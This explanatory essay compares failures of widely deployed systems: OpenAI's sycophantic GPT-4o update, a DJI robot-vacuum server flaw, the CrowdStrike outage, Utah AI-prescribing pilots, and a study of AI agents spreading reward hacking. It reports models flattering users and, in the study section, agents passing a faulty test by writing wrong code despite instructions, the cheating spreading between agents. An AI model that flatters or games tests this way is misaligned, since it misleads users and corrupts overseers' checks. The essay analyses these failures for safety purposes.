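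OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In training, the model learns to give answers that score well on a set of reward signals, and one change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that set. These ratings can favor flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Like the school bus defect, this one was latent and came from reasonable parts interacting badly.

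OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users. A longer trial would probably not have helped, because the users liked the model and the company judged it by measures such as the thumbs-up ratings also used in training. Testing could therefore miss the same problems as training. OpenAI ran no test that measured sycophancy before the release. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong.

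By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. Waymo similarly used map changes and weather limits before it had a permanent remedy for floods. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with eight weeks from the first known school bus event to the last repair. OpenAI could restore the old model without stranding anyone in traffic, but doing so couldn't undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

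### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted a digital key meant to prove that he owned that one vacuum. The servers accepted the key for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes.

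The servers checked that the key was valid, but not which vacuums it was for. In nine minutes, Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages from the devices. DJI said it had always encrypted the connection, but as DroneXL (2026) points out, encryption only protects data on its way to the server and doesn't limit what an accepted user can see there.

DJI says it found the problem itself in late January, during a routine review, and that two outside researchers later reported it too (DroneDJ, 2026). Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide* reports that DJI corrected its servers in early February. The repair was quick, and owners presumably had nothing to install. But the Romo went on sale in 2025, according to TechRadar, so the weakness may have existed for months before anyone noticed.

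A vacuum still cleans normally while a stranger watches through its camera, so the owners had no symptom to report. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that nobody misused the flaw. Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. If somebody else had recorded a family at home, repairing the server would not have deleted the recording.

### One file on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a file of new detection rules, and computers that loaded it crashed and kept restarting. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But many of the affected devices did important work. The crashes took television stations off air, disrupted flights and forced hospitals to cancel appointments, as The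 Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a counting error. In February 2024 the company's engineers introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the program that reads the rules received only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st field. One rule in the July file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

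CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all left the 21st field open, so they could not expose the error. A separate program that checks each file before release was also designed for 21 inputs, and it approved the file. A safety monitor in a car can fail in the same way if it shares a wrong assumption with the software it checks.

The counting error was a latent defect that became a worldwide outage because airlines, hospitals and broadcasters all depended on one supplier, which did not release such files in stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Recovery took much longer because computers that kept restarting couldn't reliably download a correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were back online.

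Each new version of CrowdStrike's Falcon program goes through Microsoft's certification tests, but the company can add rule files afterwards, which it classes as configuration data rather than code. Robotaxi operators face the same temptation to treat data as harmless. Waymo's maps, weather limits and blackout markings are also data. An urgent restriction can't wait for weeks of trials, but an operator could send it to a few parked cars first and wait ten minutes. A similar test would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file. CrowdStrike now releases its rule files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them.

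### When copies influence each other

Cars in a fleet fail together because their failures have a common cause, and one car doesn't usually learn a mistake from another. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, often read and build on each other's work, so a bad solution can spread from one agent to others after release.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking with six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Cheating included writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

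In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in one model and from 17% to 58% in another.

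Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and another 64 planted agents did honest work. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On another problem, no agents cheated except those planted to do so.

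The planted cheater cannot have caused all of this spread. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the live agents in its network, so much of the first-round cheating must have started elsewhere. Vaid found one likely reason in a follow-up experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did after seeing an empty record. The experiments with planted records are therefore better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's than the comparison of neighbours in the networks is.

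Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if the record showed that it had passed the check.

The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary work. They still show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem, just as testing one robotaxi could not have revealed the queue for remote assistants in San Francisco.

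### Which lessons from cars transfer?

| Case | Copies | Speed of harm | Visibility of failure | Ease of reversal | Human fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses | 3,067 cars | One car at a time, over weeks | Low, unless somebody films it | 12 days to update the fleet, but some passes continued | None in the car |
| GPT-4o | One model, 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT | Days | Noticeable, but many users liked it | About a day to restore the old version | The user, whom the flattery may mislead |
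| DJI vacuums | About 7,000 | Minutes, once someone has access | None for the owner | Quick server repair, but no way to recall recordings | The owner, who has no reason to act |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million computers | Minutes | Immediate | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, ten days for most computers to recover | Technicians and manual procedures |
| Vaid's networks | 256 agents each | A few rounds | Clear in the code, but the faulty test passes it | Partial, even after a rejection | None in the experiment |

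How quickly people discovered these failures depended more on how visible they were than on how many devices they affected. CrowdStrike's crashes were obvious immediately, while the vacuum flaw involved far fewer devices and may have gone unnoticed the longest. Outsiders can help find failures that cause no symptoms, as happened with Austin's school bus cameras. DJI had a programme that paid researchers for such reports, and the two outside researchers used it.

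Staged release also works for systems other than cars, but only if the operator measures the right thing. It would have stopped the CrowdStrike file after a few crashes, but it did not stop the GPT-4o update because people in the trial liked the faulty behavior. A small first release of the vacuums would have put fewer homes at risk, but owners still could not have seen the flaw.

Unlike a car in traffic, a chatbot can usually stop without immediate danger. Hospital computers are more like cars, since stopping them harms patients. The crashed machines had no equivalent of a minimal risk condition. For example, they could have been designed to ignore the newest rule file after two failed starts and start running again with slightly older protection.

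Human fallback is harder to carry over from cars to chatbots. A remote assistant sees a robotaxi's situation from outside, although the assistant in Austin still got it wrong. A chatbot's user often has nobody else in the conversation, and flattery affects the judgement the user needs to detect it. Companies that rely on the user as the safeguard should expect that safeguard to fail in such cases.

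### Staged release in medicine

Medicine has a ready source of human fallback in its doctors, and Utah is testing how far an AI can do without them. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a company in New York, announced a pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The stages reduce the amount of human checking, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

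| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight. This is stricter in one respect than Waymo's releases, because somebody outside the company decides whether to continue. The stages also count patients instead of miles, which measures the relevant encounters directly. The limit on treatments works like a car's operating domain. The AI handles only treatments that patients apply to the skin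 and passes anything else to clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Even so, if none of the 500 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. Nolla says it tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could have exposed more common mistakes, but tests on past cases can't show how new patients react to a treatment. In the last stage, a wrong prescription that causes no reported side effect will have only a one-in-ten chance of reaching a physician.

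Whether a system meets an agreement target also depends on how the company counts agreement. In an older Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Over the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed any renewal the first did not approve, and in 97% of cases at least one physician approved, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Under a 95% rule like Nolla's, the system would fail by the first measure and pass by the second. Neither figure covers patients whom the AI wrongly refused.

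Utah has not loosened its oversight of Doctronic as quickly as it could have. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, physicians still had to authorise every request and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside test found possible weaknesses that a dishonest user might exploit, though the state thought typical users were well protected. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging Utah to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

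The pilot continued, but on a small scale. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That is too few to reveal a rare, dangerous error, so the state should not treat the lack of serious incidents as strong evidence of safety. The small scale also limits how many people such an error could hurt while doctors are still learning where the AI goes wrong.

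### Ordinary product safety or a new kind of risk?

Some of these failures had little to do with AI. CrowdStrike's software includes AI, but the faulty rules were separate from it. The DJI flaw also affected some of the company's power stations, which are essentially large batteries, so it did not depend on the vacuums' ability to navigate. *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (Schneier, 2026) treated the flaw as another example of how insecure internet-connected devices are. The OECD's incident monitor counts it as an AI incident because the vacuums navigate autonomously (*Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, OECD, 2026). A category that includes a faulty ownership check whenever the product contains some AI won't help anyone prevent similar failures.

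Even the GPT-4o episode resembled an ordinary software failure in some ways. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account of it to a good outage report, except that the fault was in the AI's personality. OpenAI also used standard remedies, restoring an old version and promising better tests. On this view, product safety law and engineering already cover AI, and a new category would mostly create confusion.

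Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, took the opposite view in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that driving software and chatbots make the same kind of statistical guess, and therefore fail in ways that are hard to foresee and correct. Enough has happened since to check her main claims.

Cummings wrote that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors, which are harder to deal with because they are latent. The school bus and freeway defects fit this description. But Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so the new errors have not fully offset the reduction in the old ones.

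The claim that failures are hard to predict has also held up, though flooded roads and closed freeway lanes are now better examples than sudden braking for no reason, one of the main examples Cummings gave. Cummings reported that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but later data on Waymo suggest that its cars have fewer than would be expected of human drivers.

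Cummings also wrote that these systems cannot cope with missing information or assess whether their own guesses are good enough, but this is no longer true of all of them. The Waymo in Austin requested help with the school bus because it was uncertain, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported an impossible task instead of faking a solution. But the Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be impassable and drove on, and most of the models in Vaid's experiments cheated when they saw others cheat. Some systems have this ability, but a company can't assume that its own does.

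Another warning was that models need constant maintenance because the world changes. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit an articulated bus after its model estimated the position of the bus's rear as if it were an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data. Waymo's difficulties in new cities also support this warning. But maintenance is itself a source of danger, since the school bus defect, the flattering chatbot and the CrowdStrike crashes all followed updates.

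Cummings was most clearly right about the effects on a whole city. More than two years before the San Francisco blackout, Cummings's article described about 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection and trapped another driver in a traffic jam, and warned that a stopped car might keep a patient from reaching hospital. But this claim also depends least on AI, because cars with perfectly predictable software would have formed the same queue if their operator had told them to wait for the same 70 people.

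Cummings's contrast between a language model, which may produce nonsense, and a self-driving car, which can kill, has become less convincing. OpenAI has since acknowledged that behaviour like GPT-4o's can raise concerns about mental health, and an AI now issues prescriptions in Utah.

AI failures can be quicker to undo than ordinary software failures, but it is harder to show that they won't recur. OpenAI undid its sycophantic update in about five days, while CrowdStrike's customers needed about ten to recover from an ordinary programming error. But CrowdStrike could identify the exact field that caused the crash, add a check and state that the same failure could not happen again. OpenAI could only say that several changes may have contributed. New tests can show that a model is less sycophantic in the situations tested, but they can't rule out sycophancy in others. Waymo faced similar uncertainty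 when its cars again entered closed freeway lanes after the June remedy.

A written rule also controls a trained model less reliably than an ordinary program. OpenAI's published standards for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong a word for a habit of pleasing people, and nothing suggests that the model was working against OpenAI. But Adler had identified a real difference from the CrowdStrike case, where engineers corrected a number and the program followed it. The agents in Vaid's experiments had a clear instruction not to cheat and often cheated anyway.

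Product safety is therefore the right starting point, and it is probably sufficient for the vacuums and the CrowdStrike file. Systems whose behaviour comes from training need extra precautions, because their developers can't confirm that a rule works just by reading it. Developers have to test the behaviour again after each update, using measures that did not shape the training. If the system will work alongside other agents, they also have to test it in groups.
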